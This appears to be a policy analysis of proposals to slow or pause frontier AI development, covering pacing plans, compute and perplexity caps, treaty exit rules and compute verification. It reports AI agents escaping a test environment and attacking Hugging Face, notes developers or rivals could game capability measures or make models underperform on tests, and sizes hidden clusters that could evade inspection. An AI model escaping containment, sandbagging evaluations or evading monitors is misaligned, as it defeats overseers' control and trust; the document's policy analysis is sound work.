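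The damage was small, but OpenAI shut the prototype down, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had stopped training it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had halted parts of its training for safety reasons for the first time. In mid-August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, were still on hold. New safeguards would increase the compute needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent. When the monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must now pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

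OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. It had also rated another model, the then-unreleased Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level. Whatever its reason, OpenAI held back without waiting for a competitor to do the same.

A country's own system is just as dangerous when a rival refuses to hold back, so caution still lowers the overall risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries race and each runs an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. If one country cuts its own risk to 1 percent and its rival changes nothing, the total falls to about 6 percent. If the rival's risk is 20 percent, the same caution lowers the total only from 24 percent to about 21. Caution therefore removes a smaller share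 of the danger when the rival is reckless, but it still removes some. A government has to weigh that benefit against the greater chance that the rival wins the race.

Self-interest may still produce too little caution, because others often bear the harm. Hugging Face was the main victim in July. The consequences for OpenAI were mostly lost research time, extra computing and political trouble. A company that expected to avoid these would have less reason to hold back.

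The danger a capability poses to its owner is a strong reason to limit swarms of agents that act for days without supervision, but a weak reason to give up a cyber weapon that reliably obeys its operators and damages only the enemy. Even for agents, this reason lasts only until the developer believes it has fixed the problem.

If such systems are dangerous to their owners, China has the same reason for caution whatever the United States does. Bauschard says Amodei forgets this, warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that China's systems would stay obedient. That is not quite fair, since Amodei does say that projects linked to the Communist Party would risk misalignment, meaning that their systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend. But most of his case for staying ahead rests on what China could do if it avoided that risk.

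### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei argues from both the danger of the technology and the size of the American lead. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable version of the July swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

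His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team from outside, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
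- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. Evaluators can confirm that a company is holding back, but admitting them does not itself slow the company down. Amodei leaves actual limits on speed to the second step, which is understandable because a company that slowed down alone would probably lose its customers to other American companies well before a Chinese developer caught up.

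He says he didn't support a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on companies spending the time on safety.

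If China does not slow its AI development, Amodei would still support an American slowdown, but a shorter one that uses up no more than the American lead. He wants the United States to enlarge that lead in the meantime, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

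That November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on China's behaviour, because it rests entirely on the danger to AI's owner and everyone else.

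Amodei argues that restraint by one company can spread through hiring. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Altman committed OpenAI to accepting independent evaluators soon after the September essay appeared, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's example persuaded OpenAI, because the July incident had given it reasons of its own. The method would probably have less effect in China. According to Qian, Chinese developers pay researchers about an eighth of what American developers pay and can offer them far less compute, so a reputation for safety is unlikely to decide who joins them.

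### The arithmetic of spending a lead

How much restraint a lead can pay for is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead. This is close to the actual American lead if one takes Epoch AI's average of seven months and adds two, as ChinaTalk does because American developers keep their best models unreleased for longer than Chinese ones. The leader now runs at half speed for 12 months. It makes six months of normal progress in that time, so safety researchers gain six months. The follower makes 12 months of progress, and the lead shrinks from nine months to three. With normal speed counted as 1, the general rule is:

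remaining lead = starting lead + (leader's speed − follower's speed) × months of slowdown

The result changes considerably if the follower does not keep a steady pace. In the table, the leader moves at half speed throughout, and its lead is in months of progress at normal speed.

| Follower's speed | Follower's progress in 12 months | Lead after 12 months | Longest slowdown that preserves a three-month lead |
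|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 months | Follower three months ahead | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 15 months | None | 8 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 9 months | No limit |

The follower might speed up if its government pooled the chips of several companies, or if it obtained many more chips from abroad. It might slow down if much of its progress came from copying the leader. ChinaTalk estimates that dependence using work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which finds that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. A follower can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If the follower depends on the leader that much, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the upper ones.

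American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A follower that cannot copy falls further behind, so the leader can slow down for longer without losing its lead. But the follower also has less reason to slow down when the leader does, because it no longer depends on the leader's models. Copying will probably remain easiest in programming, the skill that matters most for cyberattack, because users can see the code an American model writes and the actions it takes even when its reasoning is hidden.

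Misjudging the size of the lead could do as much harm as misjudging the follower's speed. If the true lead were only four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI has measured, and the leader spent a year at half speed while the follower kept its normal pace, the follower would end up two months ahead. If the lead were 14 months, the largest measured gap, the leader would still be eight months ahead. The calculation also treats every month of progress as equal. If AI soon accelerates its own development, the last months before that point could matter far more than earlier ones, and a three-month lead might be too small.

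Many safety measures would reduce a country's lead much less than running at half speed would. The estimate of 13 months assumes that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, or four doublings. If each doubling contributes equally, giving up half of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Safeguards that added 20 percent to the compute needed for all training, rather than only parts of it as at OpenAI, would shorten it by less than one month. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. These rough figures suggest that a country with a lead of several months does not need China's consent to test and monitor its models properly.

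### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up some of its commercial lead in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. Instead, it gave access to a group of companies that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks, the company's first for a model it was not selling commercially. Anthropic still set the group a price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

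By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up little that would matter if a rival refused to follow, because it still had the model and could use it. Rivals' progress limited how long the restriction could help defenders. If open-weight models kept the lag of four to seven months that British government testers had measured on cyber tasks, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Yet five months after the launch, only about 7 percent of the entries in Anthropic's public record of reported flaws had a fix. Many organisations had not used the extra time before similar tools were likely to become available elsewhere.

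On a podcast that April, Altman acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were legitimate but called the launch "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. He was not a neutral critic. According to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for business customers and for high valuations when they go public. The flaws were real, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed. But a launch can both protect the public and advertise the product, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each purpose contributed.

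### Refusing an act whatever others do

Some restraint rests on the belief that an act is wrong in itself. If it is wrong to shut down a hospital's computers because patients will die, it remains wrong after a rival has done it. A rival's non-compliance does not directly weaken this reason for restraint, but it can make acting on it riskier. Some people would then still treat the rule as absolute, while others would break it to prevent something worse. States have seldom had to make that choice with their security fully at stake. When Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, for example, the United States kept its nuclear weapons.

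Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest recent case of a company refusing particular uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next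 Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company requested a new hearing in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two refusals are not equally easy to defend when a rival does not reciprocate. China's surveillance of its own people gives the United States no military reason to watch Americans in the same way, so that limit does not depend on what China does. Refusing to support autonomous weapons is harder to defend, because a government that took Amodei's own warning about Chinese drones seriously would want to be able to respond. A company could still object that its present models are too unreliable to use safely for the task, but that objection would weaken as the models improved.

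The dispute also shows that a company may have more to fear from its own government than from a foreign rival, since it was the Pentagon, not China, that punished Anthropic for its limits. A supplier that refuses can only keep itself from taking part, because a state can buy the capability from others or build its own. Anthropic's limits were narrow in any case, since it had reportedly placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

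### Commercial motives and other objections

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which already carries out the tests and audits it wants the government to impose on others, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, replies that having investors to satisfy does not show that Amodei cares about nothing else, and that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had such influence.

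A commercial motive doesn't make a proposal wrong, but it helps predict when restraint will end. A company will probably keep a limit that brings it customers or hampers its competitors, but its promises are less reliable once the limit hurts its business. Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions for the Pentagon is some evidence against Karpf, because the company kept them even after they led to a damaging designation and months in court.

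Karpf is more specific in criticizing the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic would either earn salaries similar to its employees' from funders with a stake in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

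The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports this criticism. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, only six days at its offices. OpenAI had also let them investigate only the attack on Hugging Face, and not how the agents had escaped the test environment, and had given them no access to the model mainly responsible. The permanent access Amodei proposes would remove some of these obstacles, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. His November proposal to require evaluators by law would answer much of this objection, provided the law also protects their independence and pay.

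In July, before Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to pacing on different grounds, after more than a thousand AI workers had signed a letter calling for it. According to Semafor, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and was surprised that the discussion was so full of doom. His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, as the decision on Mythos Preview shows, since one company chose which defenders would receive the best tool. The July incident also gives his view some support, because Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and reconstruct it with its own open-source models when OpenAI's staff got in touch. But wide access equips attackers as well, and a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. Zuckerberg's objection is therefore stronger against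 private companies deciding who gets access than against slowing down.

Other critics disagree about whether Amodei asks for too much or too little. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. The arithmetic supports Leavy if the lead is short or the follower speeds up, but not if American companies end the slowdown before the lead runs out. Qian worries instead that officials who always want a larger lead will never agree to give up any of it.

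Those who think pacing is far too little want to stop the technology altogether. Three Anthropic researchers publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent in September, according to Hawley's letter to OpenAI. Anyone who believes that may think six extra months of safety research is far too little to gain from giving up most of a nine-month lead. Yet even Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme such organisation, primarily asks for an international pause under an enforced treaty that China would also have to sign.

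## Conditional pauses and limits on capability

A pause that begins only when rivals join it is a form of conditional restraint. A pause temporarily stops the training of stronger frontier models, while a slowdown lets progress continue at a lower rate. A cap on capability lets developers advance at any speed up to a set level, which they may not exceed until they meet some condition. A ban prohibits an activity indefinitely.

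| | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it measures | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A date or an agreed warning sign | Every developer at or near the frontier | Whether large training runs have stopped | A date, or evidence that the danger has fallen |
| Slowdown | Progress that outruns safety work | The leading developers | The rate of progress | Safety work catching up |
| Cap | A model about to cross the level | Any developer able to reach it | Compute used, or what a model can do | Proof of safeguards, which raises the cap |
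| Ban | The rule taking effect | Everyone, if possible | Whether anyone is doing the forbidden work | Repeal |

Proposals often combine pauses and slowdowns. For example, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable, and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Each wait briefly pauses one kind of work, and together the waits amount to a slowdown.

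### Anthropic's pledge and the staff letter

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the new code in its codebase. It warned that AI might eventually design its successors without human help, and said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic also said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes, but proposed no terms for any of these.

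Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be right. A conditional promise can still be useful in an assurance game, but rivals cannot rely on this one until they know at what point Anthropic would stop.

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to slow automated AI research if they ever chose to, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

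About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to a rough count relayed by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The modest request made this support possible, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, thought the letter far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

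### MIRI's draft agreement

Soares's colleagues had published a much stricter plan in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. Its rules for new training runs depend on the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
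|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, so nobody could train a model of that size again, though people could keep using existing models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. The draft would therefore hold new models to as little as a hundredth of the compute that a leading developer was using that year.

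Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At a realistic rate of 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one, so a cheat with a single hidden cluster of that size would gain little.

The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers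 and intelligence work.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. These two would accept restraint conditionally, but the coalition would compel other states to comply. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure. The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed outside, and could escalate to sanctions and then to disrupting a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues consider this pressure essential because they estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

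Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such terms and suggest reaching them in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Goldstein describes even Anthropic's much looser proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

The draft may already be too late to prevent AI models from becoming capable of cyberattack. It restricts training because controlling the use of finished models would require more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues warn that both training and use would need controls once a model could cause catastrophe simply by running. Five months after they wrote this, Anthropic announced a model that turned known software flaws into working exploits. A freeze now would leave both countries with the cyber tools they have, but it would give defenders longer to fix flaws before stronger tools arrived.

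### OpenAI's evolving limits and the perplexity yardstick

A compute threshold measures how much computation a developer uses, not how capable the resulting model is. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a shared measure of progress in an essay of 22 November 2026. In the same essay, it reports, he called for agreement on how much monitoring must improve before developers cross each threshold. His superiors, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

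Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but no developer could cross one without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

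Their suggested yardstick, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Stronger models have lower loss, so a cap on capability would set a minimum allowed loss.

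A developer that learns to reach the same loss with half the compute can get around a compute cap but not a perplexity cap, as an employee of the testing organisation METR points out in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But perplexity covers only pre-training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 could have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

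Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports the figures he gave for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI:

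| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can game the measure. They could change their training methods in ways that worsened the loss without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report. Even when developers report scores honestly, the scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different passages. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

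Third, a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry more risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He concedes to Pachocki that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This is a reason to connect loss with monitoring, even if loss is a poor measure of everything else.

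Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress a perplexity cap would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. At that rate, gains that now take 12 months would take about 23 months under a cap, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because a cap would give developers a new reason to focus on whatever it did not cover.

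Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun to report some figures of this type. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of AI research, human oversight of AI agents, and how developers divide up their compute. Several measures are harder to game than one, but also harder to write into a treaty, because two governments can agree on one number more easily than on how to weigh four. A rival that wanted to stay below a limit could also make its model underperform in the tests.

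### The argument for a conditional pause

Supporters of a conditional pause rely on five premises:

1. Developing stronger AI at the present pace carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Extra time would reduce that risk.
3. No company or country can gain enough time by stopping alone.
4. The main rivals would stop if they were sure that the others had stopped too.
5. Each could find out soon enough whether the others were complying.

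They conclude that governments should build the means to pause now, and use them when the danger is great enough.

For the first premise, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something nobody has observed. Offensive AI is a more immediate reason for restraint, and it does not depend on a risk of extinction. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, as Axios reported.

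Whether extra time reduces the risk depends on how people use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. This suggests that researchers could make a lot of progress during a pause using existing models. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

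Scher and colleagues doubt that such automation would make a short pause sufficient, because an AI system able to solve the hardest safety problems might itself be too dangerous to build. They therefore want a halt that could last decades, whereas Anthropic talks of a temporary one.

The third premise holds for a long pause but not for every slowdown, because a leader can slow down for a while and stay ahead. ChinaTalk adds that revenue lost by American developers would not necessarily go to Chinese ones, so the commercial cost of slowing down unilaterally may be lower than companies fear.

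The fourth has the weakest support. Some company heads would favour a pause that everyone joined, but they cannot commit the American or Chinese government, and neither government seems willing to join one. Governments could change their minds after a serious accident, and the July letter makes most sense as preparation for that possibility. Someone can support the letter's request and still doubt that the rivals would agree to a pause today.

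Supporters also disagree about when to begin. Anthropic and the signatories of the letter want the option to pause later. Scher and colleagues would stop as soon as an agreement was possible, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A pause triggered by observed capability could begin after a developer had already trained the model it was supposed to prevent.

### Objections to a pause and the answers to them

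Critics can object that a cap on compute would not stop methods from improving out of sight. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years. MIRI's answer is the ban on research, which would slow the average rate of progress, but Scher and colleagues admit that progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

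AI may also make the research ban harder to enforce. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The figures depend on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. Even so, if existing models can do much of the work, a few people could do research that once took a large team, and watching several thousand experts would no longer be enough to enforce the ban.

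A second danger is that chips accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden surge when it ends. If a country's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, it grows 16-fold in two years. A training run that would have taken six months at the start would then take 11 days. MIRI estimates that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to keep existing AI services running. They rely instead on inspectors at every large cluster and on governments willing to act quickly if inspectors raise the alarm.

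Pausing would also sacrifice benefits. Supporters answer that people would keep today's models and that specialised systems could go on improving. This is a good reply for self-driving cars, but a weaker one for medical or scientific discoveries that require a stronger general model. A longer pause would forgo more benefits, so this objection counts more heavily against MIRI's halt than against Anthropic's temporary one. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

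Finally, a pause would concentrate power in those who enforce it. MIRI's council would decide who may train a model, while its members' governments tracked chips and monitored researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could control superintelligence. But this could happen only if somebody built a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which they consider unlikely. They also suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. These would help, and the United States and China, the council's first two members, would check each other. Other countries would have much less protection, particularly because a freeze would leave those two with the strongest offensive AI.

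### How a pause should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should happen at the end of an agreement, a question most proposals barely discuss. He assumes that China and NATO members have agreed on a ceiling for training compute and raise it in steps. He finds little guidance in eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None specified how its members would know they had achieved its purpose, and most exit rules covered states that wanted to leave early.

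Finke grades possible exit conditions by whether they track the actual risk, whether states can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

| Condition for raising the ceiling | Follows the risk | Verifiable | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
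| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He considers the first criterion, which favours progress in safety research and resilience, the most important. It is hard to define how much progress is enough. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first test would have raised its ceiling too early.

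Parties could also manipulate the conditions. Companies eager to resume would aim to satisfy the wording of a safety requirement, whether or not they achieved its purpose. A state that benefited from the pause could stage an AI incident to prolong it.

Finke would postpone the choice with a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft conditions on rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. MIRI's draft has no end date. It would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and a consensus that their methods worked. Ending it would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

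If a pause has a fixed end date, developers can prepare to race as soon as it ends. In a prisoner's dilemma, a fixed end date can also undo the whole agreement. Neither side has anything to lose by cheating in the last month, because there is no later cooperation for the other to withdraw. Since both sides expect cheating in that month, they also have nothing to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An option to extend the pause helps, because neither side can then be sure which month is the last. In an assurance game the problem is much smaller, because each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

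States may also leave an agreement before it ends. Under Finke's terms, a party could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to finish a frontier data centre. The clause is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up, and Finke would leave it out if no such country existed. Such clauses have caused trouble before. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and many governments still do not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan had to give two years' notice before it left the Washington Naval Treaty in 1936, so other navies had far more time to respond than four months would allow.

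Four months' notice would protect the United States much better than China. A party that gives notice can use the time to collect data, write code and assemble chips, then begin a large training run on the day the pause stops binding it. The other party can prepare too, but if America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, as Parrack estimates, a run that took American developers one month would take Chinese developers about nine. China would have good reason to demand a longer notice period, or a limit on how many chips each side may hold when the pause ends.

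## How compliance with AI limits could be checked

A limit on chips or training runs restrains a rival only if someone can check compliance. Daley examines a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set size unless it declares the run in advance and lets the other side monitor it. Both could still build stronger models, but each would have warning of the other's large runs. Daley considers this agreement weaker than a cap on capability but still useful.

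Laws in both countries would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare reports from these records with lists of chips, and ask for access to a site if the two did not match. Other countries would also have to cooperate, because some of the chips are on their territory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking into two parts. The secretariat must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres. It must also work quickly, because if it discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other government learns of the violation without having had any warning.

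### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a government wants to cross it secretly within six months. Assume that it uses Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that training makes use of half that capacity. Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds. Then

chips needed = threshold / (operations per second × utilisation × time)

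= 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 12,700.

At about $31,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $400 million. If each draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site would need about 16.5 megawatts. These figures scale in proportion to the threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips to cross it in six months | Power | Chips to cross it in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 127 | 0.165 MW | 380 |
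| 10²⁵ | 1,270 | 1.65 MW | 3,800 |
| 10²⁶ | 12,700 | 16.5 MW | 38,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 127,000 | 165 MW | 380,000 |

The last column shows why fast detection helps even when it is imperfect. A cheat who expects inspectors to find the site within two months needs three times as many chips, which makes the site easier to find. Newer chips would reduce the numbers, and poor connections between chips would increase them.

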